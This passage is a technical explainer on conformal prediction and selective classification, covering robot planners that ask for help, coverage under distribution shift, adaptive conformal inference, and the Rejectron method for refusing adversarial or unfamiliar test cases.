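As with the clinic's older patients, a good average can hide poor results on one kind of request. If 5% of requests involve heating something in a metal bowl and the robot gets all of them wrong, it can still meet its 85% target by succeeding on 89.5% of the rest.

Ren and colleagues report a case in which KnowNo's set was too small. The counter held a Sprite, a Coke and a bag of chips, and the person asked the robot to put the soda in the drawer. Only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer, passed the threshold, so the robot did not ask for help. That happened to be what the person wanted, but Ren and colleagues attribute the result to the model's bias towards top drawers. Someone who preferred the middle drawer could get the wrong result every time they gave the same instruction.

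Coverage also doesn't usefully limit the error rate among actions the robot takes without help, when nobody sees a wrong option before the robot acts on it. In the kitchen test, the robot planned wrongly in 13% of cases and acted without help in 33%. If all the wrong plans were among the unassisted ones, about 39% of those would have been wrong, though the actual share may be much lower.

### Why no method covers every individual case

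*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies conditional coverage, which must hold for each case separately and not just on average. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) had already proved that no useful method can provide it for every possible population.

The argument concerns cases that never repeat exactly, such as a patient with a particular combination of precise measurements.

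1. Take one such case and a tiny region around it. A finite data set almost certainly contains nothing from that region.
2. The data would therefore look the same if, inside the region, the right answer were always some arbitrary value y.
3. The method must reach its coverage target in that altered population too, so its set for this case must include y with a probability of at least 85%.
4. The same reasoning applies to every possible value of y.

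If the answer is a number, the average length of the prediction interval must be infinite. With five options, the same reasoning requires an average set of at least 0.85 × 5 = 4.25 options. A method could meet this requirement without looking at the scene, by listing all five options 85% of the time and none the rest of the time. The theorem does not strictly apply to written descriptions of a kitchen, because they can repeat, but a scene too rare to appear among 400 calibration cases poses nearly the same problem.

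Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, that coverage reach the target in every group that makes up at least a certain share of cases. An easy but wasteful way to meet it is to calibrate for much higher coverage overall. With an 85% target and groups of at least 5%, the designer calibrates for 99.25%. At most 0.75% of cases are then misses, and even if all of them fell in one group of 5%, that group would still have 85% coverage. With 400 calibration cases, the threshold would depend on the third-largest score, and the robot would ask for help in almost every case. Barber and colleagues proved that when the measurements vary continuously, no method can do essentially better without assumptions about the population.

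If similar cases tend to have similar answers, a method can learn from a case's neighbours and come closer to conditional coverage as the data grow. Unfamiliar cases have few neighbours, so the method works least well on them, although these are where the robot most needs it.

### Coverage by group

A more practical approach is to define the groups in advance. The designer might calibrate one threshold for requests involving heat and another for all other requests. Successes on the easy requests could then no longer make up for failures on the metal bowls, because the heat group would have its own 85% target. If each group reaches its target, the overall rate also stays at 85% when heat requests become more common.

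Small groups give less reliable thresholds. If 20 of the 400 calibration scenes involve heat, coverage in that group varies from one calibration batch to another with a standard deviation of about 7.5 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for a threshold based on all 400. Groups can also overlap, as when a request involves both heat and glass. Barber and colleagues handle this by using the widest interval that any of the case's groups requires. They also show that the impossibility result applies again if the designer asks for coverage in too many groups relative to the number of cases.

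Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, instead fit a single formula that sets the threshold from all the groups a case belongs to. A group can depend on the right answer as well as the input, and a case can belong partially to a group. In tests on income prediction and toxic comment detection, the method gave more accurate coverage within groups than the methods they compared it with. None of these approaches protects a group that the designer did not think of. For example, within the heat group, a robot could handle plastic bowls well but fail on every metal one.

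### When the right action is not on the list

Conformal prediction chooses only among the candidates it receives. In the kitchen example, the description mentions a top drawer and a middle drawer, but the language model listed a top drawer and a bottom one. Read literally, the list has no action for a person who wants the middle drawer, so the right answer is the fifth option, "an option not listed here". If that option passes the threshold along with others, the robot asks for help, and the person can supply the missing action.

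This works only if the model assigns enough probability to its list being incomplete. In the example, the unlisted option got 0.04 and was excluded. The robot would still ask about the two drawers, and the person could correct it. If the top drawer had been the only option left, the robot would have gone ahead without asking. The permitted 15% failure rate covers such mistakes as long as they are about as common as during calibration. In a kitchen with unfamiliar appliances, the model may miss the right action more often, and the guarantee then no longer limits the failure rate.

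The scene description can also be incomplete. Ren and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their method, along with the assumption that the robot can carry out what it plans. If the object detector reports "a bowl" and omits that it is metal, neither the list of possible actions nor the threshold can correct the error. In the food-sorting test, the detector confused dark items such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so the researchers kept these items out of the same scene, which they could not do in someone's home.

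### The dispute over average guarantees

Barber and colleagues argue that marginal coverage is not enough in practice, because patients want predictions that are accurate for them and don't benefit from accurate predictions for other people. Marginal coverage is an average, so it also counts every failure equally, as Geifman and El-Yaniv's certificate did. A robot that fetches the wrong drink in 15 of 100 tasks gets the same score as one that fetches the wrong drink in 14 and starts a microwave fire in another.

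*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) raises a different objection, that a prediction set lists plausible answers without their probabilities. Someone who wants the best average result therefore has no single best way to choose from the set. The paper accepts that sets suit people who want to avoid the worst outcome, as they may in medicine. KnowNo largely avoids the problem of choosing from a set by asking for help whenever more than one option remains.

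Defenders reply that the guarantee holds for any model. This matters because, as Angelopoulos and colleagues stress, modern models are hard to analyse directly. More accurate models produce smaller sets and, under further conditions, stronger forms of coverage. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) offers evidence that people can use the sets effectively. The impossibility theorem also weakens the critics' case, since any rival method that guarantees accuracy for each individual has to make assumptions about the population.

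An owner can use the robot's average failure rate to estimate roughly how many failures to expect in a month of familiar requests. The average is a poor guide to whether the robot should be allowed to use the microwave, because a single failure there can cause irreversible damage. For that decision, the owner needs a separate target for requests involving heat, or a rule that the robot always asks first.

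### Later systems and unfamiliar tasks

*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) uses conformal prediction when translating instructions into temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. *ENCP* (2026) uses it for robots that follow written directions through a building.

Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods on AmbiK, a harder set of kitchen tasks. KnowNo's data contain 170 ambiguous instructions, in scenes with three or four objects. AmbiK has 1,000, each paired with a clear version of the same request, and its scenes contain many more items. In AmbiK, the robot should always ask about personal preferences, such as which mug to use, but rarely about details that common sense settles, such as whether to wash vegetables for a salad.

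Every method had trouble with these tasks when tested with four language models, including GPT-4. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that the probabilities a model gives its options are probably a poor measure of its uncertainty. Conformal coverage does not depend on good probabilities, but the number of questions the robot asks does. A robot that asks about the vegetables and not about the mug could still meet its average target. AmbiK supplies the answers needed to recalibrate each method on AmbiK's tasks, so it mainly tests how the methods handle harder requests. It is weaker evidence about how a robot calibrated in one kitchen would perform in another.

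*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reduces the number of questions a robot asks by training the language model further before calibration. It adds a penalty when the prediction set contains both the right action and a rival. With a threshold of 0.2, a right action at 0.6 and a rival at 0.3 give a penalty of 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. If the right action is below the threshold, the penalty is close to zero, and ordinary training first raises that action's probability. The program recalculates the threshold periodically as the model changes, and the designer calibrates the finished model as usual. In a simulated grid world, the trained model asked for help less often than models trained without the penalty or with an earlier version of it.

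Wang and colleagues also ran the system on a real robot, with tasks and surroundings that differed from those in training and calibration, and they report that it performed well. This is direct evidence about unfamiliar tasks, but only the ones they tried. The conformal proof does not cover these tasks, because they did not come from the calibration population. The training could also do harm in a new setting, since a model that has learned to rule out alternative actions on familiar tasks may also rule them out when it should ask for help.

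## Market and electricity forecasts when conditions drift

Lost coverage is easier to measure in forecasting than in robotics, because the true value often arrives soon after the forecast. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) used Australian records from 1996 to 1999 to predict how much electricity passed between New South Wales and Victoria, given prices and demand in each state. They kept 3,444 morning readings and set a 90% coverage target. Ordinary conformal prediction reached 85.2% coverage. When they shuffled the same readings into random order, which makes them exchangeable, coverage rose to 89.9%.

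Coverage fell short mostly in the middle of the period. Transfers were noisier then than at the start, so intervals based on earlier errors were too narrow. Several methods can recover some of the lost coverage, but each needs information about the change. This can be the new mix of inputs, a judgement about which past data are still relevant, the outcomes of recent forecasts, or a limit on the size of the shift.

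### Weights for a known change in the inputs

Ordinary conformal prediction counts every calibration score equally. Under covariate shift, some calibration cases resemble the new conditions more than others. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives each input x a weight w(x), which is how common x is under the new conditions divided by how common it was under the old ones. The method uses these weights to set the threshold for each new case.

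1. Compute the weights of the n calibration cases and the new case.
2. Divide each weight by the sum of all n + 1 weights, so that the resulting shares add up to 1.
3. Sort the calibration scores and add up their shares, starting from the smallest score, until the total reaches 1 − α. The score at that point is the threshold.
4. If the calibration shares never reach 1 − α, include every possible answer.

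The total in the third step leaves out the new case's share because the method treats that case's unknown score as infinitely large.

Suppose the clinic whose share of patients over 70 rose from 10% to 50% has a calibration set of 89 younger and 10 older patients. Each younger patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each older patient gets 0.5/0.1, or 5, so one older patient counts as much as nine younger ones. Because older patients tend to have higher scores, the threshold rises, and average coverage for the new mix returns to at least 90%.

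Weighting makes the threshold less stable. A common formula for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the clinic, the effective sample size is about 36, so the 99 weighted cases estimate the threshold about as precisely as 36 equally weighted ones would.

The fourth step makes the method abstain on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the weights of 99 calibration cases add up to 99. If a new case has a weight above 11, it takes more than 10% of the total, so the calibration shares cannot reach 90% and the set includes every answer. With this calibration set, the method therefore abstains on any input that is more than eleven times as common as before. An input with no counterpart in the old conditions would have an infinite weight and a share of 100%. The theorem excludes such inputs, but sets include every answer at much smaller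 weights. The extreme measurement that Chow's machine classified with near certainty would get a set with both classes, provided the designer knew that such measurements had become common.

Designers rarely know the weights, but they can estimate them from unlabelled inputs by training a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, the estimated weight is p/(1 − p).

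Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They simulated a shift by drawing test cases with some inputs favoured over others, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a 90% target. Average coverage was 82.2% without weights, 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. One of their two estimators, a random forest (a collection of decision trees), assigned a probability of 1 that an input was new in about 2% of cases. This produced infinite weights, so they capped the probability at 0.99. A designer might instead have the system abstain when the probability is 1.

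The estimate requires a batch of inputs from the new conditions, so it may come too late for the first unfamiliar case. The method also handles only covariate shift, so reweighting the inputs can't fully account for transfers that become noisier at the same prices and demand.

### Weights that favour recent data

Barber and colleagues drop the assumption about how the data change. The designer chooses the weights without looking at the data and gives more weight to cases that are probably similar to the new one. For a time series, a natural choice is ρ raised to the power of the case's age in steps, with ρ slightly below 1. At ρ = 0.99, a reading from 69 steps ago counts half as much as a new one. The new case gets a weight of 1, and the rest of the procedure is the same as above.

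The guarantee depends on how much the new case differs from the old ones. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same outcome. For independent cases, the bound is:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σ sᵢ dᵢ

Here sᵢ is calibration case i's share of the total weight, and dᵢ is the total variation distance between its distribution and that of the new case. The proof swaps the new case with case i. If the two distributions are close, the swap hardly changes the probability of any event, so the usual ranking argument still nearly holds. When the data are exchangeable, the distances are zero and fixed weights do not reduce coverage.

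Barber and colleagues work out the bound for two patterns of change:

- **Gradual drift.** If the distance grows by at most ε with each step into the past, the lost coverage is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99, an ε of 0.0001 gives a maximum loss of 2 percentage points, and an ε of 0.001 gives 20.
- **A sudden change k steps ago.** The loss is at most ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.99, this is 99 points after one step, 37 after 100 steps and 5 after 300.

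A smaller ρ discounts old conditions faster but uses less data. With a long history, the new case gets about 1 − ρ of the total weight. If ρ is 0.9 or less, the calibration cases hold less than 90% of the weight, so at a 90% target every prediction set includes all possible answers.

The bound applies to changes in the scores, which can be much smaller than changes in the data. For example, drift in a feature the model doesn't use does not reduce coverage. The bound also applies to ordinary conformal prediction, where all weights are equal, which helps explain why that method often works tolerably on data that are not quite exchangeable.

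Barber and colleagues used full conformal prediction, which refits the model for each candidate answer instead of setting aside a calibration set. They compared the ordinary method with two variants, one that added fixed weights and one that also gave recent data more influence when fitting the model. In a second test, on the 2020 US presidential election, they fitted the model to 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone and predicted the change in the Democratic vote in 1,957 counties elsewhere. The weights favoured counties whose populations in 2016 were similar to the population of the county being predicted.

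| Method | Electricity, true order: coverage | Average interval width | Electricity, shuffled: coverage | Election: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.2% | 0.565 | 89.9% | 74.3% |
| Fixed weights | 89.0% | 0.606 | 90.8% | 82.0% |
| Fixed weights and weighted model | 89.3% | 0.527 | 90.8% | 84.0% |

On the electricity data, the weighted model gave better coverage and narrower intervals than the ordinary method, because it predicted the recent readings more accurately. On the election data, weighting recovered more than half of the lost coverage, but coverage was still 6 points below the target. Western counties may have differed from eastern ones in ways that their 2016 populations did not reflect.

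Barber and colleagues state that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the new case comes from a distribution with no resemblance to the earlier data. Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, likewise conclude that none of the weighted methods is reliable when a shift may be large, sudden and unknown. They point instead to a weaker guarantee, which applies to average coverage over a long stream of forecasts.

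### Adjusting the error level after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, provide such a guarantee by changing the error level instead of the weights. After a miss, the next set is built for a lower error level and so tends to be larger. After a hit, it is built for a slightly higher one. The rule is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where α is the target error rate, αₜ is the error level used at step t, errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true value and 0 if it did not, and γ is the step size. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.45 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.05. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, and the level settles only where misses occur about 10% of the time.

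Gibbs and Candès used this rule to forecast stock-market volatility, measured as the square of a stock's daily return. Each day they refitted GARCH, a standard volatility model, to the previous 1,250 trading days, about five years. The nonconformity score was the forecast error divided by the forecast, and the threshold came from the last 1,250 scores. They started the error level at 10% with γ = 0.005, and compared the results with a version that kept the level fixed at 10%.

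Gibbs and Candès tracked coverage in moving windows of 500 days. If misses were independent and occurred 10% of the time, coverage in such a window would vary with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The adaptive method stayed within the range expected from chance, while the fixed method strayed far from 90%. The fixed method failed on Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis, but the adaptive method did not. Gibbs and Candès tested twelve stocks and chose four for their main comparison because the fixed method clearly failed on them, so that comparison overstates how often it fails. The adaptive method did well on all twelve.

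When Gibbs and Candès used the plain forecast error as the score, without dividing it by the forecast, coverage swung much more widely, even with the adaptive rule. Errors grow with volatility, and dividing by the forecast removes much of this variation, so the rule has less to correct.

### What the long-run promise covers

Gibbs and Candès prove that, for any sequence of data, the error rate over the first T steps differs from α by at most

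(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

where α₁ is the starting level. With a 10% target, a start at 10% and a step size of 0.005, this is 0.905/(0.005 T), or 181/T. The maximum difference is about 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.8 points after 10,000. For a daily forecast, 10,000 trading days are about forty years. For half-hourly electricity readings, 10,000 steps take seven months.

Most of that slack allows for too few errors. The proof shows that αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Each miss lowers αₜ by a known amount, so the number of misses can exceed 10% of the steps by at most (0.1 + 0.005)/0.005 = 21. After 1,000 steps, that means at most 121 misses, an error rate of 12.1%.

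The extra misses that the guarantee allows can come in a row. Starting from an error level of 10%, 23 consecutive misses push the level below zero, and the set then includes every value. In principle, the method could be wrong on each of the first 23 days of a crisis without violating the guarantee, or for longer if a calm period had raised the level beforehand. The guarantee offers no protection on the first surprising day, when the set depends on an error level and scores from before the change.

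A larger step size shortens the delay. Under a simplified model of changing conditions, Gibbs and Candès find that the best step size is the square root of twice the average change in the ideal error level between time steps. If the ideal level moves by 0.1 percentage points a day, the best step size is about 0.045, and three misses in a row are enough to make the set include every possible value. In calm conditions, though, a step size this large makes the sets swing between too wide and too narrow. Gibbs and Candès left open how to choose the step size automatically. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) addresses this problem with a method tested on stock volatility and COVID-19 case counts.

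Long-run coverage is also no evidence that the sets are useful. A rule that returns every value on nine days out of ten and an empty set on the tenth has 90% coverage, just as a robot could reach 85% by listing all its options 85% of the time and none otherwise. The adaptive method can do something similar, since it includes everything when the error level falls below 0 and nothing when it rises above 1. A system that asks for help whenever its set is large could then be asking on arbitrary days, so anyone assessing it should check the size of its sets and its coverage over shorter periods.

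The method also needs the true outcome after each step. A stock price is known the next day, but a diagnosis may take weeks, and some outcomes never become known. Gibbs and Candès list delayed outcomes and outcomes that arrive in large batches as open problems. If a clinic refers uncertain patients and discharges the rest, misses among the discharged patients may never reach the update rule. Its error level would then keep rising while coverage fell.

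### Planning for the worst shift of a given size

A designer who has no outcome data from the new conditions can instead assume a limit on how much they will differ from the old ones. According to Gibbs and Candès, Cauchois and colleagues (2020) set a maximum distance between the old and new distributions, then find an error level low enough to keep coverage at the target for any shift within that distance.

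The calculation is simplest with total variation distance, because coverage can fall by no more than that distance. If the designer assumes the distance is at most 0.05 and wants 90% coverage, calibrating for 95% is enough. With 99 calibration cases, the threshold becomes the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. If the assumed limit is 0.1 or more, the designer has to calibrate for 100%, and the set includes every answer.

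Unlike the adaptive method, this one offers protection from the first day, but its sets are larger every day, even if nothing changes. It can also be far too cautious. For the clinic's change in age mix, the total variation distance was 0.4, so coverage could have fallen by as much as 40 points. It actually fell by 16. Planning for a shift of this size would have meant listing every diagnosis for every patient. The right limit also can't be estimated from the calibration data, so the designer has to guess it, and the guarantee holds only if the shift stays within that guess.

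### Estimating the loss without labels

New inputs often arrive long before their true answers. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) uses these inputs to reweight the calibration cases, without assuming that only the inputs have changed. Because a shift affects coverage only through the scores, the method measures the distance between the old and new score distributions. It uses optimal transport, the least work needed to move the probability in one distribution until it matches the other. For single numbers such as scores, this distance equals the area between the two cumulative curves.

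The true scores of the new cases are unknown, but a classifier can compute a score for every possible answer. Suppose it gives an image probabilities of 0.7 for a cat, 0.2 for a dog and 0.1 for a fox. If the score is 1 minus the probability, the true score must be 0.3, 0.8 or 0.9. Taking the lowest possible score for every image gives one distribution, and taking the highest gives another, with the true distribution between them. Correia and Louizos use these two distributions to prove an upper limit on the average loss of coverage over all possible coverage targets, then search for the calibration weights that minimize this limit.

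The lowest and highest scores can be far apart, so they also tried a narrower range. For one end, they drew each image's label from the model's probabilities, as if those probabilities were correct. For the other, they drew it uniformly at random, as if the model's predictions were uninformative. The true distribution usually lay between these ends in their experiments, but this isn't guaranteed.

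They tested the methods on iWildCam, a set of photographs from wildlife cameras, and ImageNet-C, a set of ordinary photographs with added damage such as noise and fog. The target coverage was 90%, with 300 labelled images from the old conditions and 300 unlabelled ones from the new. The table gives coverage and the average number of labels in a set for their narrower-range version and three alternatives, including estimated weights of the kind Tibshirani and colleagues use. The last column approximates what calibration with labelled images from the new conditions would achieve.

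| Images | No correction | Estimated covariate weights | Optimal transport | With new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 79.6%, 24 | 80.3%, 26 | 88.2%, 46 | 90.0%, 52 |
| Mild damage | 78.7%, 3 | 84.0%, 5 | 94.8%, 29 | 89.8%, 11 |
| Severe damage | 29.8%, 3 | 48.2%, 29 | 84.0%, 266 | 89.7%, 339 |

The covariate weights worked well on five measurements of a wing but much worse on photographs, where it is hard to estimate how common an input is. Under severe damage, optimal transport recovered most of the lost coverage, but its prediction sets averaged 266 labels per image. Even calibration with new labels needed an average of 339, because the classifier could no longer recognize the images. A set that large is in effect an abstention, and a better threshold cannot make it more informative.

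Under mild damage, the optimal-transport sets were nearly three times as large as they needed to be. Correia and Louizos warn that when there is little or no shift, their weights can give worse coverage than leaving the calibration data unweighted, so they recommend checking for a shift first.

### Testing a stream for broken exchangeability

Barber and colleagues point to work by Vovk and others that uses conformal scores for such a check. Each new case's p-value is the share of scores so far, including its own, that are at least as large as its score. With ties broken at random, the p-values of an exchangeable stream are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A small p-value can be grounds for refusing a single case, such as one patient's record, while a run of small ones suggests that conditions have changed.

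The test works like a series of bets at fair odds. The stake starts at 1, triples whenever a p-value is 0.1 or less, and otherwise shrinks to 7/9 of its value. In an exchangeable stream, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so the bets make no money on average. An operator can therefore check the stake after every case and raise an alarm if it reaches 100, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how long the stream runs.

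If 30% of p-values are 0.1 or less after a change, the stake grows by about 17% per case and typically reaches 100 after about 30 cases. Detection takes longer if the stake has shrunk during a calm period. After 100 exchangeable cases, the stake will typically have fallen to about 0.00001, and the same change would take about 105 cases to detect. Restarting the bets at intervals avoids this longer delay but causes more false alarms. The p-values also return towards normal as scores from the new conditions join the comparison, so the test may never detect a change that it misses early.

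If the score uses the true answer, the test cannot run until that answer is known. A score based only on the input, such as its distance from the training data, can be computed immediately but cannot detect a change in the answers for familiar inputs. In the example above, a single case can at most triple the stake, so even an extreme first day could not raise it from 1 to 100.

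## Handwritten letters: refusing when test cases may be anything

A classifier that has learned lower-case handwritten letters may later receive capitals, or thousands of copies of one letter that it misreads. The methods for drifting forecasts can handle such changes only if someone can put a bound on their size, estimate them or supply outcomes. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves that a classifier can keep its errors low on test cases from any distribution, even one that an adversary chooses. To do this, it must be allowed to refuse cases and must see the test cases, without their labels, before it decides which to refuse.

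The proof assumes that one fixed rule, from a family the designer knows, gives the right answer for every input, old or new. New cases need not resemble old ones. The paper's examples include a system trained on lung scans made before 2019, which may miss the signs of COVID-19, and a filter for explicit images, which spammers evade by continually altering the images.

### Why refusing is not enough

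Suppose the inputs are numbers, and the right answer is "yes" inside some unknown interval and "no" outside it. The training examples are "no" at 1, "yes" at 4 and 6, and "no" at 9. Every interval that fits them contains all the numbers from 4 to 6, but its lower end could be anywhere between 1 and 4, and its upper end anywhere between 6 and 9. If every test case is a 3, a classifier that must answer can only guess. A classifier that refuses to answer in those two ranges makes no errors, whatever the test cases are.

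Refusing is not enough if the correct answer is "yes" only inside some interval on a line and every training answer is "no". With 1,000 such examples spread over the line, the interval could lie in any gap between neighbours. If a classifier answers "no" in every gap, an adversary can make it get every case wrong by putting all the test cases inside the interval. Refusing in every gap would prevent this, but the classifier would then refuse almost every familiar case too.

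The classifier can solve this problem by using the unlabelled test cases. It refuses every case in any gap that holds more than, say, 50 test cases and answers "no" elsewhere. The interval lies within a single gap, so at most 50 answers are wrong. Familiar cases would spread thinly over the gaps, so the classifier would refuse few of them.

The same reasoning applies to images. Anyone who finds one image that a classifier mislabels can send it thousands of times. Each copy looks ordinary, but the training data contains no such cluster. The selective classifiers for tumour images process each image in a batch separately, so they would answer every copy.

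### The definition of PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues call the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled ones from Q, and returns a selective classifier. It is a PQ learner if, for any P, any Q and any rule in the family, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ, given enough examples:

refusal rate on P + error rate on Q ≤ ε

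The error rate here is the share of all test cases, including refused ones, that the classifier answers wrongly. If the classifier answers 30% of the test cases and its error rate on Q is 20%, two thirds of its answers are wrong. A low error rate on Q therefore limits the selective risk only when the answer rate is high.

The definition limits refusals only on familiar cases because no method can limit them on new ones. If the test cases have nothing in common with the training examples, refusing all of them may be the only way to avoid errors. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the refusal rate on Q is at most the refusal rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q. For the clinic whose patients became older, that distance was 0.4, so a classifier that refuses 10% of the original patient mix would refuse at most 50% of the new one.

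This limit can be far too pessimistic. Suppose the training photographs show 100 species of mushroom in equal numbers, and the test photographs show nine of those species and one new one, also in equal numbers. The total variation distance is 0.91, but the classifier needs to refuse only the photographs of the new species, which are a tenth of the test set.

### How Rejectron chooses what to refuse

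If the designer knew how common each input was under P and Q, they could simply refuse any input that is more than, say, ten times as common under Q as under P. Weighting for a known shift uses the same ratio of frequencies. But samples don't reveal this ratio when there are very many possible inputs. Two samples of 100 from the same million equally likely inputs will usually share no member, just like two samples from populations that don't overlap.

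Rejectron, an algorithm by Goldwasser and colleagues, searches for a second classifier that fits the training data equally well but gives different answers on the test cases. It does not estimate the training or test distribution.

1. Fit a classifier h, from the chosen family, that makes no errors on the training examples.
2. Among the classifiers in the family that agree with h on every training example, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test cases not yet refused.
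3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test batch, refuse every input on which they disagree and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop. The classifier h answers every input that remains.

In the interval example, let h be the interval from 4 to 6, with ε at 10%. The ten test cases are 2, 3, 3.5, 5, 5, 5.5, 7, 8, 10 and 12. The interval from 2 to 8 also fits the training examples and disagrees with h on five test cases, so Rejectron refuses numbers from 2 up to 4 and numbers above 6 up to 8. In the second round, every interval that fits the training examples agrees with h on the remaining five cases, so the search stops. If the batch had contained only fives and tens, Rejectron would have refused nothing.

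The program can find the rival by ordinary training on a data set that contains n + 1 copies of each training example, labelled with h's answer, and one copy of each remaining test case, labelled with the opposite of h's answer. Misclassifying one training example counts as n + 1 errors, which is more than misclassifying every remaining test case, so the best classifier for this data set matches h on the training examples and contradicts it on as many test cases as possible.

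URejectron, a variant, ignores the training labels. It looks for any two classifiers in the family that agree on all the training inputs but disagree on many test cases. The method suits tasks with more than two answers and works alongside any separately trained classifier, but it can refuse too often. If many test cases fall between 4 and 6, an interval that covers only those cases and one that covers nothing agree on all four training inputs. URejectron refuses those cases, although the answer must be "yes" given the labels at 4 and 6.

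### Why the guarantee holds

Rejectron limits errors because the true rule is a possible rival to h. The true rule belongs to the family and agrees with h on every training example, since both are right on all of them. If h answered more than a share ε of the test batch wrongly, the true rule would disagree with it on those cases and the search would continue. So when Rejectron stops, h has answered at most a share ε of the batch wrongly.

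The limit on refusals is harder to prove. Rejectron never refuses a training example, because every rival agrees with h on all of them. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. A limited number of classifiers therefore determine what Rejectron refuses.

The VC dimension d measures a family's flexibility as the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2, because no interval gives "yes, no, yes" to three numbers in order. A family with VC dimension d can label 2n inputs in at most (2n)ᵈ ways, which limits the number of possible refusal patterns.

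Suppose 2n familiar cases are split at random into n training examples and n fresh ones. If a pattern refuses s of the 2n cases, the chance that all s land in the fresh half is at most 1 in 2ˢ. When n is large enough relative to d/ε², this chance remains small even when summed over all the patterns that refuse many cases. Rejectron is then unlikely to refuse many fresh familiar cases after refusing none in training.

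### What the bound allows

With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron refuses at most a share ε* of cases from P and errs on at most 2ε* of cases from Q, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

With a VC dimension of 10, 100,000 labelled examples and 100,000 unlabelled ones, ε* is about 0.099 at 95% confidence. The classifier could then refuse up to about 10% of familiar cases and make errors on up to about 20% of new ones. With a million examples of each kind, these limits fall to 3.4% and 6.8%. If a classifier from the same family were trained on 100,000 examples and tested only on familiar cases, the standard bound would limit its error rate to at most 0.4%.

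The limits are tighter for the batch that Rejectron has already seen. With 100,000 cases of each kind, it errs on at most 5.9% of that batch and wrongly refuses at most 5.9%, counting only cases that the adversary has left unchanged. These limits hold even if the adversary knows h and the training data. The designer can lower the limit on errors in the batch to 1%, but this raises the limit on refusals of familiar cases to 35%.

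Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some families no learner can do much better. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for ten unknown integers between 1 and 2,828 and "no" for all others. Training cases are drawn evenly from the integers up to 800,000, but test cases only from those up to 2,828. After 100,000 training examples, the learner has seen only about 12% of the integers that can appear in testing. If it refuses the rest, it refuses about 0.3% of familiar cases. If it answers "no" to them, it errs on about 0.3% of test cases, and answering "yes" causes far more errors. More unlabelled cases do not help, because the learner faces the same difficulty even if it knows exactly where the test cases come from.

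Apart from a logarithmic factor, the lower bound and Rejectron's limits both shrink as the square root of d/n. In this example, though, the unavoidable total is about 0.3%, while Rejectron's limits add up to 30%. The 10% and 20% are upper limits, so Rejectron may do much better on a real task.

### Repeated errors and capital letters

Goldwasser and colleagues ran two experiments on EMNIST, a public collection of handwritten characters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 lower-case images of the letters a, d, e, h, l, n, r and t, and tested them on two batches of 48,000. Half of each batch was fresh lower-case letters. The other half differed:

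- **Repeated errors.** For each letter, an adversary took the first image that the classifier misread and made 3,000 near-copies, changing one pixel each time by at most 4 steps on a 256-step scale.
- **Capitals.** The test batch included 3,000 capital versions of each letter, and the right answer was the same as for the lower-case letter.

The experiments used the simplest form of URejectron, with a single round. One model learned to tell training images from test images, and the system refused any image that this model scored as clearly a test image. The system was tested with a random forest, which misread 3.6% of familiar letters, and with a small neural network, which misread 1.3%. Plots of error against refusals show that, at a suitable threshold, error and refusal rates were low in both experiments. Most of the refused images were repeated errors or capitals.

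For comparison, they trained SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns which cases to refuse without using the test batch, and set it to answer 70% of cases.

| Test images | Refused | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar lower-case letters | 21.1% | 0.02% |
| Lower-case letters and capitals | 45.9% | 0.8% |
| Lower-case letters and repeated errors | 24.0% | 76.8% |

Of the two experiments, only the one with repeated errors is evidence that a system needs to see the test batch, because SelectiveNet handled the capitals well. The 76.8% error rate probably describes only the adversary's half of the batch. SelectiveNet answered 76% of the whole batch, and the repeated errors made up half of it, so even if it had misread every one, its error rate across all the answers it gave could not have passed about 66%.

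Near-identical copies are the easiest kind of cluster to detect, so an adversary who expected this defence could instead use many different images that the classifier misclassifies. Rejectron's guarantee covers such an attack, but the experiments used a simplified system to which the guarantee does not apply.

### Where the assumptions break

Rejectron requires the right answer for each input to stay the same. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that a change in the law could change which images count as illegal. Similarly, a new strain of disease with familiar symptoms would change the correct diagnosis. In both cases the inputs would look the same as before, so Rejectron would not refuse them.

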